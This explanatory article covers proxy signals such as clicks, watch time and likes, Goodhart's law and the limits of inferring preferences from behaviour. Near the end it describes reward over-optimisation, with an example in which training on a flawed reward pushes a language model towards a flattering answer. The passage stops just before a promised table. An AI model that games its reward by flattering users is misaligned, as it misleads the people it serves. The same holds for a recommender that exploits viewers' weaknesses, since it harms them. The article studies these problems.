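# Proxy signals: how intelligent agents learn from observable behaviour in place of unobservable preferences

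## What a proxy signal is and why designers use one

A proxy signal is an observable quantity that designers use in place of something they care about but cannot record. Designers of search engines, recommender systems and AI assistants would like to provide what users want, or what is good for them, but software cannot log either directly. It can log clicks, viewing time, thumbs-up ratings and which edits to a draft a user keeps. Designers train their systems on these signals and expect them to rise and fall with how well the systems serve users. Researchers were already doing this for web search in the mid-1990s, and video services and social networks now do it on a far larger scale.

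The designers of a video service might want to know whether a viewer is glad to have watched what it recommended. The recommending program is an agent because it chooses which videos to show in pursuit of a goal and adjusts its choices based on what happens. The viewer's gladness is the target, which is what the designers want the agent to serve. They can't measure it directly, but they can record that the viewer clicked on the video, stayed for eleven of its fourteen minutes, pressed "like" and then started another. Any of these facts can serve as a proxy signal for the target.

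The "like" is explicit feedback, a judgement the viewer gives deliberately. The eleven minutes are implicit feedback, behaviour that the service records as evidence of a preference although the viewer did not mean it as a message. In *Recommending based on Implicit Feedback*, Jannach, Lerche and Zanker distinguish the two by whether the user intends to give the system an opinion, but they acknowledge that the distinction is not always clear. Someone who gives a film five stars may want to remind herself that she liked it or tell other people about it, and may never think of the recommender. Companies use the looser term "engagement" for measured use of a product, including clicks, replies, time spent and return visits.

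### The learning loop

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, describe the interaction between an intelligent software agent and a person as a repeating cycle. The agent chooses something to show, and the person's response both reveals information and determines the agent's reward. In a working recommender, the cycle has five steps.

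YouTube says its inputs include which videos a viewer chooses, ignores or dismisses, how long and how much of each video the viewer watches, and any likes, shares, comments and survey answers. Engineers then need a rule for which of these events count as success. For the recommender described in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016), they treated a completed video as a positive example, according to a PyImageSearch tutorial (2023). Short clips make the rule harder to write, because a 30 per cent threshold treats three seconds of a ten-second clip the same as three minutes of a ten-minute one. *Formulating Video Watch Success Signals for Recommendations on Short Video Platforms* (Saket, Velugoti and Mehrotra) proposes replacements for such percentage rules. *Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender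 System* (Pan, Chang and colleagues, 2023) describes skipping as the easiest feedback for a short-video app to collect, but skips are ambiguous, since a viewer may skip a clip because it bores her or because she saw it yesterday.

Next, engineers train a model to predict the logged behaviour. Given a viewer and a video, it outputs a probability for each action, such as 0.30 that she clicks and 0.01 that she presses "like". Engineers judge the model by how well it predicts these actions, so they don't need to know whether the viewer is glad.

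The third step turns several predictions into one number. If p₁(v), p₂(v) and so on are the predicted probabilities of each action for video v, and w₁, w₂ and so on are weights that the designers choose, then

score(v) = w₁p₁(v) + w₂p₂(v) + w₃p₃(v) + …

The weights amount to a reward function, the rule that scores an agent's behaviour during training. Suppose the agent earns w₁ points whenever the viewer clicks, w₂ whenever she finishes and w₃ whenever she presses "like". The score is the number of points the agent can expect from showing that video. Burr and colleagues write the choice in the general form that economists use, in which the agent multiplies the probability of each outcome by its utility (a number for how good the outcome is), adds up the results and takes the action with the highest total. This utility is the agent's own, which a designer fixed in advance, and the formula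 does not include the viewer's utility.

The fourth step is to act, usually by showing the videos with the highest scores. This rule for choosing actions is the agent's policy. In the fifth step, the service logs what the viewer does and adds the new records to the next round of training. Those records cover only the videos the agent chose to show, so the agent helps produce the data it learns from.

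A small example with invented numbers shows how much a ranking depends on the weights. The service has three videos to offer one viewer, and its model has made three predictions about each.

| Video | Click | Finish | Like | Score: clicks only | Score: clicks + 2 × finishes | Score: clicks + 2 × finishes + 20 × likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation of car crashes | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | **0.30** | 0.50 | 0.70 |
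| Next episode of a serial | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.20 | **0.56** | 0.76 |
| Guide to repairing a bicycle | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.24 | **1.04** |

Each set of weights ranks a different video first, even though the viewer and the predictions are the same. A designer who thinks a "like" is strong evidence that a viewer is glad will give it a large weight. The designer cannot confirm that belief from the log, because the log doesn't record whether viewers are glad.

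Real systems have the same structure. In xAI's *X algorithm*, the published code behind the main feed of the social network X, a model predicts the probability of each kind of engagement with a post, and the post's final score is a weighted combination of these predictions. In 2023, when the network was still called Twitter, it released part of an earlier version, including the weights. A like counted for half a retweet, a reply for 27 retweets, and a reply that drew an answer from the original author for 75, according to Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* The reply weight was the same whether the reply was furious or grateful. The formula accounted for displeasure separately, by placing a heavy weight on negative feedback such as "not interested in this tweet", according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does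 it tell us?* The same article adds that platforms often change their weights, and that Twitter had already revised the file containing these weights once since releasing it.

The same action can also mean different things on different devices. In PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, YouTube director Beaupré explains that time spent may matter more on a television, while YouTube may learn more from a like or dislike on a phone, where the button is easier to reach. YouTube therefore has no single ranking of signals for every viewer at every moment.

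### Why designers do not simply ask

The simplest reason for using a proxy is that the target is a state of mind, such as gladness, which designers cannot observe directly. Even a truthful survey answer is only a report of that state, so it is also a proxy. It may well be a better proxy than behaviour, which raises the practical question of why designers so often use behaviour when they could ask people.

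Most users do not respond when a service asks for ratings. Jannach and colleagues point out that some popular products on Amazon collect many ratings, but most of the catalogue has none. In some settings, asking would be inappropriate. For example, a social network that suggests new friends can hardly ask its members to rate each other. Rating also takes thought, and users may see no benefit from it.

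When users are reluctant to give judgements, designers can pay other people to judge instead. Search engine developers used to train their systems on judgements from experts, who read documents and marked them relevant or irrelevant to a query. Joachims writes in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* that he turned to records of clicks because this method was difficult and expensive.

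Answers about preferences can also come late. A recommender has to choose the next video within seconds, but a viewer may not know until the next morning whether the evening was well spent. Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at Google, says in AI Podcast Clips' *YouTube Algorithm Basics* that YouTube began surveying viewers because some of them, looking back, would rather have gone to bed or read a book. Viewing time alone would have counted in those videos' favour.

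People cannot always say what they want. Someone who searches for a topic she knows little about may be unable to describe the document that would help her. A five-point scale reduces a mixed opinion to one number, and many users rate a film's quality when the service needs to know how much they enjoyed it. Jannach and colleagues suggest that, for these reasons, behaviour may be the more reliable guide in practice. This is a stronger reason to use implicit feedback than convenience, but it holds only where watching something is a sign of enjoying it. Jannach and colleagues also point out that a shopper may buy a present for a friend or be disappointed by what arrives, and that a long viewing time can come from interest, confusion or a telephone call.

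Finally, users already produce the behaviour. A website has to register a click to open the page, and keeping the record takes almost no extra work. Because clicks are so plentiful, each survey answer has to be much more informative than a click for surveys to be as useful.

### Two early designs

Boyan, Freitag and Joachims (1996), in *A Machine Learning Architecture for Optimizing Web Search Engines*, built a search engine called LASER for about 30,000 pages on the computer science server at Carnegie Mellon University. Its rankings depended on eighteen adjustable numbers, such as the extra credit for a search term that appeared in a page's title. To set these numbers well, the researchers needed to know which results were good. They made a "design decision" to keep the interface simple, so LASER recorded which results users followed instead of asking them which were good. Each result came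 with a detailed abstract, so they reasoned that users could judge a page before clicking and that a clicked page was very likely relevant.

A ranking's score was the average position of the pages the user clicked, so a lower score was better. Someone who searched for "vegetarian restaurant" might click on a page of restaurant reviews and on a guide to Indian food in Pittsburgh. A ranking that put those pages first and second scored 1.5, and one that put them sixth and sixteenth scored 11.

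To check the measure, the builders tested three ranking methods that they believed they could already rank from worst to best: a crude count of matching words, a standard method that gives more weight to distinctive words, and one they had tuned by hand. For four weeks, LASER picked one of the three at random for each of 1,400 queries. The builders then scored every method on the clicks from all the queries, including those that another method had answered. The averages were 36.3 for the crude count, 25.9 for the standard method and 16.2 for the hand-tuned one, which was the order they expected.

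If Boyan and colleagues had judged each method only by the clicks on its own results, they would have learned almost nothing. Those scores were 6.3, 6.2 and 6.0, with no significant difference. People clicked near the top of whatever list they saw, which Boyan and colleagues called presentation bias. They corrected for it by giving equal weight to queries from each method, a remedy they described as ad hoc. Clicks depended on both the page and its position in the list, and the agent controlled only the position.

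They then had the computer search for better settings, using 150 logged queries and varying ten of the eighteen numbers. In live use, the learned and hand-tuned rankings did not differ significantly on the overall measure (13.7 against 14.1). On their own results alone, the learned ranking did somewhat better (4.9 against 5.3), a difference in which the builders had 88 per cent confidence. This is weak evidence that the learning improved anything, because the same kind of comparison had failed two months earlier to distinguish the crude word count from the good engine. The experiment does show that clicks, corrected for position, could recover a quality ordering that experts already held. The builders also thought that if LASER kept retraining on its own users, people might change how they used it as it changed, and the settings might never stabilise.

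Goecks and Shavlik (2000), in *Learning Users' Interests by Unobtrusively Observing Their Normal Behavior*, used signals that users were even less likely to intend as messages. Their agent ran alongside the Internet Explorer browser and was meant to learn a person's interests well enough to fetch suitable pages overnight. Few people would label pages for it, so it counted the links they clicked, how much they scrolled and how much they moved the mouse. The paper argued that readers who care about an article scroll through it and follow its links, while those who don't care leave. A bookmark was probably the best single sign of interest, but people bookmarked too rarely for the agent to learn from it. Designers face this tradeoff wherever they choose a proxy, because the more informative signals are scarcer than the vague ones.

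Some of the proxy signals were themselves measured indirectly. The software used mouse activity as a sign of interest, but it could not measure mouse movement accurately. Instead, it counted changes in the text of the browser's status bar, which mostly occur when the pointer crosses a link.

In the test, one of the two researchers browsed 200 pages, playing the part of someone curious about machine learning. From 107 key words and phrases, the agent learned to predict the share of links he would click with a typical error of 0.07, where the average share was 0.20. For scrolling the error was 0.05 against an average of 0.40, and for mouse activity it was 0.13 against 0.70. The researchers did not compare these errors with those of a program that guesses the average every time, so it is hard to say how much the agent had learned. They also tested only whether the agent could predict the behaviour.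 They hypothesised that scrolling and clicking follow a person's real interests, but said they had not yet tested this. They hoped that having more examples would make up for the signal's lower quality, and would have accepted a hundred automatic examples in place of each page that a user labelled by hand.

### Preference or weakness

In *Shortcuts to Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Nello Cristianini (2019) argues that three shortcuts made modern AI workable. Researchers relied on statistical correlations instead of trying to model how language or vision works, gathered data that already existed "in the wild" instead of producing their own, and used implicit feedback instead of asking users what they wanted. The third shortcut concerns proxy signals, and his example of it is the LASER team's decision to record clicks.

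Cristianini objects that behaviour reveals more than preferences, because people also click on things that they cannot resist but would not endorse on reflection. Suppose two viewers each watch five episodes in a row, one with pleasure and the other wishing she could stop. If the log records only what they watched, a model trained on it will make the same predictions for both and offer each a sixth episode. Cristianini concludes that such an agent cannot tell a preference from a weakness, and that its designers may have built a specialist in exploiting its users' weaknesses. Economists who infer preferences from choices, under the name of revealed preference, face a version of the same difficulty. In their joint paper, Burr and colleagues argue that the agent learns that an item was rewarding enough to click, but never why. They also observe that technical writers often treat "maximising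 relevance" and "maximising the click-through rate" as one goal, although the two can differ.

On this account, the danger grew when designers carried the method from search to recommendation. The algorithms hardly changed, but a click became weaker evidence of what the person had wanted beforehand. LASER's users typed in a question and read an abstract before they clicked, whereas a recommender's users may not have asked for anything. A good search result also ends the exchange, while a recommended video can leave the viewer wanting another, so a successful recommendation can increase the desire that the agent is measuring.

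The objection is logically correct for agents that see only clicks and viewing time, but an agent that also receives survey answers has some information with which to tell the two viewers apart. Describing YouTube's surveys in remarks that Search Engine Journal reported, Beaupré said that the company is trying to learn how viewers feel about the time they spend, beyond what they do. Behaviour may also reveal more about a person than any single click suggests. *Can Machines Read our Minds?* (Burr and Cristianini, 2019) examines how machines infer psychological traits and mental states from samples of online activity. An agent with that ability might recognise a compulsion, but whether it would then spare the viewer or exploit her depends on its reward function.

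Cristianini concedes that without the shortcut, the field would have been "stuck" with asking people what they wanted and how satisfied they were, questions that people resist and often cannot answer. He would still like regulators to restrict agents in some domains to explicit feedback. The concession is probably too generous for recommender research, much of which developed using large collections of star ratings, but it seems fair for web search and for the great majority of products that nobody rates.

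### Goodhart's law

Every design described so far acts on a correlation that was observed when nobody was acting on it. Goodhart's law says that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The law comes from monetary policy, and the economist Charles Goodhart offered it as a joke at a conference in Sydney in 1975. The British authorities had adopted a new way of managing the money supply in 1971, and *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) recounts the troubled results. Central banks of the period based policy on measures of money that had seemed reliably related to the rest of the economy. In a later recollection, reposted as *Goodhart's Law* (2018), Goodhart says that some weakening of these relationships was to be expected after the oil shock and inflation of 1973 and 1974, but he was struck that they failed worst for the measures the authorities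 had chosen as targets.

Later writers have distinguished several ways a proxy signal can fail. For the video service, the obvious one is clickbait. While the service ranks videos by some other rule, a click on a title is fair evidence that the viewer wants what the title promises. Once it ranks by predicted clicks, videos with misleading titles rank highly, so uploaders write more such titles, and a click comes to show that the title was good at attracting clicks.

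## Theory: what behaviour can and cannot reveal about preferences

Behaviour can mislead designers even when no uploader is chasing clicks, because a complete and accurate record of what people do may fit several explanations of what they want. Economists faced this problem after 1938, when one of them proposed defining preferences by choices. Computer scientists faced it again around 2000, when they began writing programs that infer a goal from behaviour.

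### Preference defined by choice

Economists once explained choices by the pleasure people expected from them, which nobody could measure accurately. In 1938 Paul Samuelson suggested that economists "start anew" and define preferences by choices, leaving out mental states, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). On this view, a shopper who takes apples when she could have had pears for the same money prefers apples, whatever she feels about them.

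The definition works only if choices are consistent. Osmani's *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* states the basic requirement, the weak axiom of revealed preference: someone who has chosen x when y was available must not choose y on another occasion when x is available. A viewer who picks a serial over a documentary on Monday and the documentary over the serial on Tuesday breaks this rule. If her choices contain no such reversals, and no cycles among three or more options, an economist can assign each option a number so that she always chooses the available option with the highest number. In 1967, Sydney Afriat proved a version of this for shoppers with budgets.

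The numbers form a utility function, but they only summarise choices. Cristianini's two viewers, one contented and one who wishes she could stop, can both pass every consistency test, and they get the same numbers.

The economist Amartya Sen criticised this programme in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and *Rational Fools* (1977). He objected that people's choices have causes other than their preferences. A viewer may click on a video because she wrongly believes it explains how to mend her bicycle, or open the app at every bus stop out of habit.

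Sen gave most attention to a cause he called commitment. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, say the 1977 paper rests on a distinction between self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Sympathy means that other people's welfare affects your own, so you still gain when you help a friend out of sympathy. A committed person acts because she thinks she ought to, even if it leaves her worse off. For example, a volunteer moderator might watch hundreds of violent clips to the end because somebody has to decide which ones to remove. Someone who saw only a log of the videos she finished could wrongly conclude that she enjoys violence.

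Even the consistency test depends on motives. In Sen's best-known example, which Osmani retells, a polite guest leaves the last apple on the table but would happily take one from a full bowl. Her choice between an apple and no apple reverses, which breaks the weak axiom, yet both times she wants an apple and doesn't want to look greedy. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives or values. Samuelson had hoped to avoid any such reference. Most economists never adopted his definition in its strict form, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that economists and psychologists now mostly treat preferences as mental evaluations. On that view, choices are evidence about preferences and have to be interpreted.

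### Inferring a reward function

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function and a program searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program observes a policy, usually a person's, and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published an early algorithm for this in 2000. The approach is attractive because a goal carries over to new circumstances better than a habit does. If a commuter's usual road is closed, a program that has inferred that she wants to reach work by nine can find another route, while one that has only copied her turns can't help.

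The method needs a description of the situations the person can be in, the actions available to her in each, and the chance that each action leads to each new situation. A reward function R assigns a number to each pair of situation and action. In the simplest version, the program accepts any R under which the observed policy yields at least as much reward as any other policy.

Far too many reward functions fit the observed behaviour. If R is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, including the observed one. Doubling every reward or adding ten to each leaves the optimal policies unchanged. A function that gives one point for whatever the commuter actually does, and nothing for anything else, also fits perfectly. Ng and Russell's algorithm chose the reward function under which the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. That rule yields a single answer, but it was the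 programmer's choice and did not come from the data.

A preference is identifiable if the available data could in principle single it out from all the others that fit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, review two familiar ways this can fail. The first is the doubling and adding just described, which is mostly harmless because the ranking of outcomes stays the same. The second is seeing the person in too few situations. A commuter who always takes the motorway may like motorways or may like arriving early, and an observer can find out which by watching on a day when the motorway is slower. Both explanations wrongly assume that people act optimally.

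### The noisy-rational model

The usual way to allow for mistakes is to assume that people make them at random, and make costly ones less often. In the noisy-rational model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where exp is the exponential function and β measures how reliably the person picks what she values more. At β = 0 she chooses blindly, and as β grows she almost always takes the best option. With two options, A and B, the formula becomes

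P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

Suppose a viewer chooses the serial over the documentary on 73 per cent of evenings. The table gives three accounts of her choices, using invented values.

| Account of the viewer | Value of serial | Value of documentary | β | β × difference | P(serial) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild preference, fairly reliable | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Values doubled, β halved | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 |
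| Prefers the documentary, tends to pick the worse option | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.73 |

Her choices depend only on the product of β and the difference in values, so even a million evenings of data would not be enough to tell the accounts apart. In the first two, she has the same preference but holds it with different strength. This matters when an agent has to make trade-offs. If she shares a television with someone who picks the documentary on 73 per cent of evenings, the agent cannot tell from the data which of them would be more disappointed.

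The third account reverses her preference. Researchers exclude it by requiring β to be positive, but this is an assumption about the person, and nothing in the viewing log supports it.

The model also treats errors as random, but many are systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that repeated mistakes in one direction bias the inference. If the viewer regrets watching the serial every time, the model still counts each evening as evidence that she values it, so more data raises the probability it assigns to the wrong answer.

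### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer can infer about a person's preferences without assuming anything about how she errs. They divide the person into two parts. The reward function R represents what she wants, and the "planner" p is the procedure, biases included, that turns wants into behaviour. A pair (p, R) fits if p, applied to R, produces her policy π, which specifies what she would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows π, so more observation cannot help.

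The first result is that behaviour alone rules out no reward function, because any reward function fits the observed policy π when paired with a planner that ignores its input and always produces π. An agent that acts on a guess about the reward function can do great harm by the person's real standards. Using an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, the paper shows that for any policy the agent adopts, some reward function it cannot exclude makes the loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

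A planner that ignores its input is an absurd model of a person, and the natural response is to prefer simpler explanations, as scientists do elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't help. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Here are four explanations of the viewer who watches five episodes and wishes she could stop:

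- She wants nothing, and fixed habits produce everything she does.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing, and she chooses perfectly.
- She hates everything she does and unfailingly picks the worst option.
- She enjoys the serial, would rather sleep, and gives too much weight to the next few minutes.

Most people would choose the last explanation, but the other three are close to the minimum length. Anyone who has a fitting pair can run it to obtain her policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. Each of the other three needs only that program and a few extra lines. The sensible explanation has a further rival, which adds almost nothing to its length and reverses the signs of both the wants and the planner. In that version, she wants the opposite of what we thought and pursues it backwards.

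These results hold for programming languages in which basic operations, such as negation and finding a maximum, are short to write. One could contrive a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. The paper also conjectures that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it must specify the size of each bias, such as how much more an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. The case against simplicity does not depend on this conjecture, because the mirror image alone is enough to show that simplicity cannot be used to distinguish a preference from its opposite.

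Observers therefore need a belief about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as a mistake, that does not come from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. The need for one supports Cristianini's complaint about preference and weakness, because a recommender's designers cannot learn which of the two a click reflects by collecting more clicks.

### Alice at the poker table

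Examples about people who want nothing or always choose wrongly make the result seem remote from ordinary life. Stuart Armstrong offered a more realistic case and returns to it in *Figuring out what Alice wants*. Alice is playing the last round of a poker game against Bob. She holds four tens, and only one possible hand could beat her. Bob has been betting very confidently, so she may or may not believe that he has it. She can fold or call, which means matching his bet and comparing cards.

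Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob and must call or fold. She calls if she wants money and thinks she has the better hand. She also calls if she is attracted to Bob, wants to put him in a good mood by losing, and thinks he has the better hand. She folds if she wants money and thinks he will win, or if she wants to lose and thinks she would win. An observer who sees her call learns something about the combination of belief and desire but nothing about either one separately. Asking her may not help, since poker players have reasons to hide how they read a hand, and people often hide whom they find attractive.

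An observer could try to tell whether Alice loves Bob or money by also watching how she responds when Bob flirts, what she tells her closest friends, or what she does after glimpsing his cards. Armstrong accepts that this would normally settle the question, but argues that it does so because the observer brings a detailed model of how humans behave. In principle, an Alice who loves Bob could act in every situation exactly like an Alice who loves money. We dismiss that possibility because she wouldn't be recognisably human, and that judgement is a normative assumption.

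He is therefore fairly optimistic, and calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". In *Humans interpreting humans* he proposes making explicit the assumption that one person's model of another's preferences and rationality is evidence of what the other really prefers. Nearly everyone agrees that a man who turns red, shouts and throws a punch is probably angry, and that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. A program could learn these shared rules of interpretation and apply them to anyone.

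A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* objected that the rules people use to read each other are no easier to identify from behaviour than their preferences are. Armstrong agreed, but thought the problem could be solved by looking inside the process that produces the behaviour, because two programs with identical outputs can differ in how they represent options as better or worse. As the commenter replied, looking inside people in this way would require neuroscience that does not yet exist. The proposal is best taken as an explanation of why human judges are good at inferring preferences, and hence why designers ask people to interpret behaviour, rather than as a method an agent could already use.

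### Modelling the mistakes

A more practical reply is to write known biases into the model. In an example from Owain Evans and colleagues (2016), someone heading for a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Under a noisy-rational model, this implies that she likes doughnuts. Their model also allows for a person who overvalues whatever is close at hand, and it estimates the bias and the preferences together. If she takes a longer route that avoids the shop on other days, the bias becomes the better explanation, because someone who just loved doughnuts would have no reason to avoid it.

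Armstrong (2016), in *What does an imperfect agent want?*, calls this approach "modelled irrationality" and suspects that some automated version of it is the best way to establish what people want. The approach still assumes that the researchers' list contains the biases that matter and that each one is a mistake. A person who says she enjoys being spontaneous might deny that her visit to the doughnut shop was a mistake, and the route data could not prove her wrong.

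Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the biases instead of listing them. They trained a neural network to imitate the person's planner. The method needs either some tasks on which the researchers already know what the person wants, or the assumption that she is close to noisily rational, which the network uses as a starting point. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that some such information or assumption is unavoidable. The known tasks are more informative, but someone must first find out the person's goals by other means. In experiments, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but it relied on an approximate planner that lost more accuracy than the learning gained.

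Still, a weak assumption can make an otherwise useless record of behaviour informative. For example, it is hardly controversial to assume that people who take detours around a temptation probably do not endorse giving in to it. In practice, designers have to decide which assumption to make and what extra data it requires.

### A user in two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, make one such assumption and work out its consequences for a feed of posts or videos. They compare a platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping he would take it away. The platform in their model aims only to make users happy, so greed does not explain its mistakes. It measures users' happiness by session length.

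Two systems share control of the user. System 1 is impulsive, and if an item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next. Otherwise system 2, which is reflective and looks ahead, decides whether to stay. Four numbers describe the situation:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of what she would otherwise do with the time one item takes.
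- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks system 1, which the paper calls "moreishness".

A session has two phases. In the first, the user still wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W to her. In the second, system 2 has had enough, but she cannot leave until an item fails to hook system 1. That takes p/(1 − p) further items on average, and each costs her W. Adding the phases gives

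expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, system 2 foresees this, and she doesn't open the app. The following cases use invented numbers, with W = 1.

| Feed | v | q | p | Session length (items) | Net value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Holds her interest longer | 2 | 0.857 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
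| More moreish | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 2 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| Slower, less valuable items | 1.25 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 2.5 |

An A/B test, which assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares what they do, would show sessions growing from four items to seven in both the second and third rows, although the user gains three units of value in one case and loses three in the other. If the platform keeps making the feed more moreish, sessions lengthen until the user gets no value from them, and with one further increase she quits "cold turkey". A user's measured engagement can therefore peak just before she leaves.

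Moreishness isn't always bad. Kleinberg and colleagues also consider content whose value rises with its pull, as it might for a gripping documentary. Suppose v = 2 + p and q stays at 0.75. The user is best off at p = 0.5, where sessions average five items and are worth five units, compared with four at p = 0. Up to that point, longer sessions mean a happier user. But a platform that maximises session length will raise p to about 0.88, where sessions average 11.5 items and are worth nothing.

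The last row of the table shows a failure that can occur without weakness of will. A user who wants to repair a tap may sit through ten slow videos when one short one would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, the content that maximises engagement can serve users worse than the best available content only if it is more moreish, or if it holds their interest longer while offering less value per item.

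Engagement is a good proxy when neither can happen to any great extent, which is to say when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. The paper puts a limit on the damage. If p never exceeds a, and v always stays within b of some typical value v₀, then maximising engagement costs the user at most

2b × (session length at her optimum) + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

When a and b are both 0.05, v₀ is 2 and the best session has four items, the loss is at most about 0.5 out of a possible value of about 4. If a rises to 0.5, the limit on the loss rises to about 2.5, and the guarantee is of little use.

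A platform cannot check these conditions from session length, so the paper suggests data that reflect decisions system 2 controls. The platform could ask users how much time they had wanted to spend, and any time beyond that would indicate p. It could also count visits, because a feed that lengthens sessions while fewer people choose to open the app is probably moreish. Or it could insert a suggested break, which gives system 2 a chance to act, and see how many people leave.

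Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2's preferences are the user's real ones, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary. This seems right for late-night scrolling but is less clear for someone whose reflective self is joyless and over-strict, and the model cannot distinguish the two cases. The model also assumes that users predict their own lapses correctly. People who underestimate their lapses would keep opening an app that makes them worse off, so the number of visits would be a less reliable warning.

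### What it costs a user to correct the system

A user who understands all this might try to train the algorithm by ignoring whatever tempts her. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) extends the two-system model to ask how far ahead the user must look for this to be worthwhile. System 2 now decides whether to engage with each recommendation, and system 1 decides for how long. The algorithm maximises engagement and keeps revising its estimate of what kind of user she is.

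There are two kinds of item, tempting and quiet. Everyone spends longer on the tempting kind, but some users get more reward from the quiet kind. Shirali's example is someone who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. The same person might want to hear the singer in the evening, and other users want to hear her all day, so it makes sense for the algorithm to keep offering her songs.

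To change its estimate, the worker has to turn down songs she would have enjoyed somewhat. Where people like her are too few to alter the algorithm's opening recommendation, she gains by refusing only if

planning horizon > r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

where r is the reward from each kind of item and the horizon is roughly the number of future recommendations she takes into account. If calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 8, she must look more than five recommendations ahead. If the singer is worth 9, the figure rises to ten, because refusal costs more now and gains less later. A user with a shorter horizon accepts every tempting item. The algorithm goes on serving them, and her behaviour gives it no reason to stop.

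A small inconvenience can help users signal their preferences. Suppose the service adds a button that signals disinterest and takes a little effort to use, equivalent to 1 on the same scale, and suppose the singer's songs keep the user listening twice as long as calm music does. The required horizon then falls from 5 to 3.5. The button lets her signal what kind of listener she is without refusing every song, and the effort helps to make the signal credible because users who want the singer have no reason to press it. Twitter's "not interested" option served a similar purpose when people used it.

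These figures come from a model that assumes users know exactly what each item is worth to them and the algorithm knows how each kind of user behaves. Users who are unsure what they want would find the task harder. The result still weakens a common defence of engagement ranking, that people can train the feed by ignoring what they dislike. This works only if they look further ahead than the impulsive behaviour that caused the problem would suggest.

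### Whether preferences are the right target

All of this work tries to recover a person's preferences. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target. A ranking of outcomes leaves out the reasons behind it, so it cannot distinguish a whim from a principle. People also hold values they cannot put on a single scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. An agent that fits a utility function to that person's choices will still assign a number to each outcome.

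Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system follow standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. A tutoring program would have to teach well by standards that students, parents and teachers could accept. A student's request for the finished answer would not settle what the program should do, even if she sincerely wanted it.

Defenders of preferences have replies to both points. An incomplete ranking can still guide action. Osmani explains that Sen recommends choosing an option that no alternative beats, even when a person cannot name a best one. On whims, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few philosophers equate well-being with satisfying any preference whatever, but a number defend refined versions of the idea. Sen wrote of people's preferences about their own preferences. For example, a student who wants the answer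 tonight may also want to be someone who can work it out. Defenders can add that negotiating a standard still relies on preferences, because it means asking people what they would accept.

The defence is philosophically strong, but it makes the designer's job harder, because the log records the student's request for the answer as soon as she types it, while her wish to manage without help may not show until the examination, if at all.

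## Theory: what happens when an agent optimises an imperfect proxy

Suppose designers have defined the target and found a signal that rises and falls with it in their logs. The correlation between the two measures how closely the signal tracks the target in ordinary data, but it can be a poor guide to how much of the target an agent achieves by picking whatever scores highest on the signal.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example in which a language model has three possible answers to a prompt.

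| Answer | How often the model gives it at first | Chance that it is acceptable | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward is 60 per cent true acceptability and 40 per cent some irrelevant feature, such as flattery, that answer C has a lot of. Across the model's ordinary answers, reward and acceptability have a correlation of about 0.88, so a developer who checked the reward would think it was a good one. Training then multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to one. A smaller λ means harder optimisation. Gans gives the values at the two ends of the following table, and the rest are calculated from his formula.

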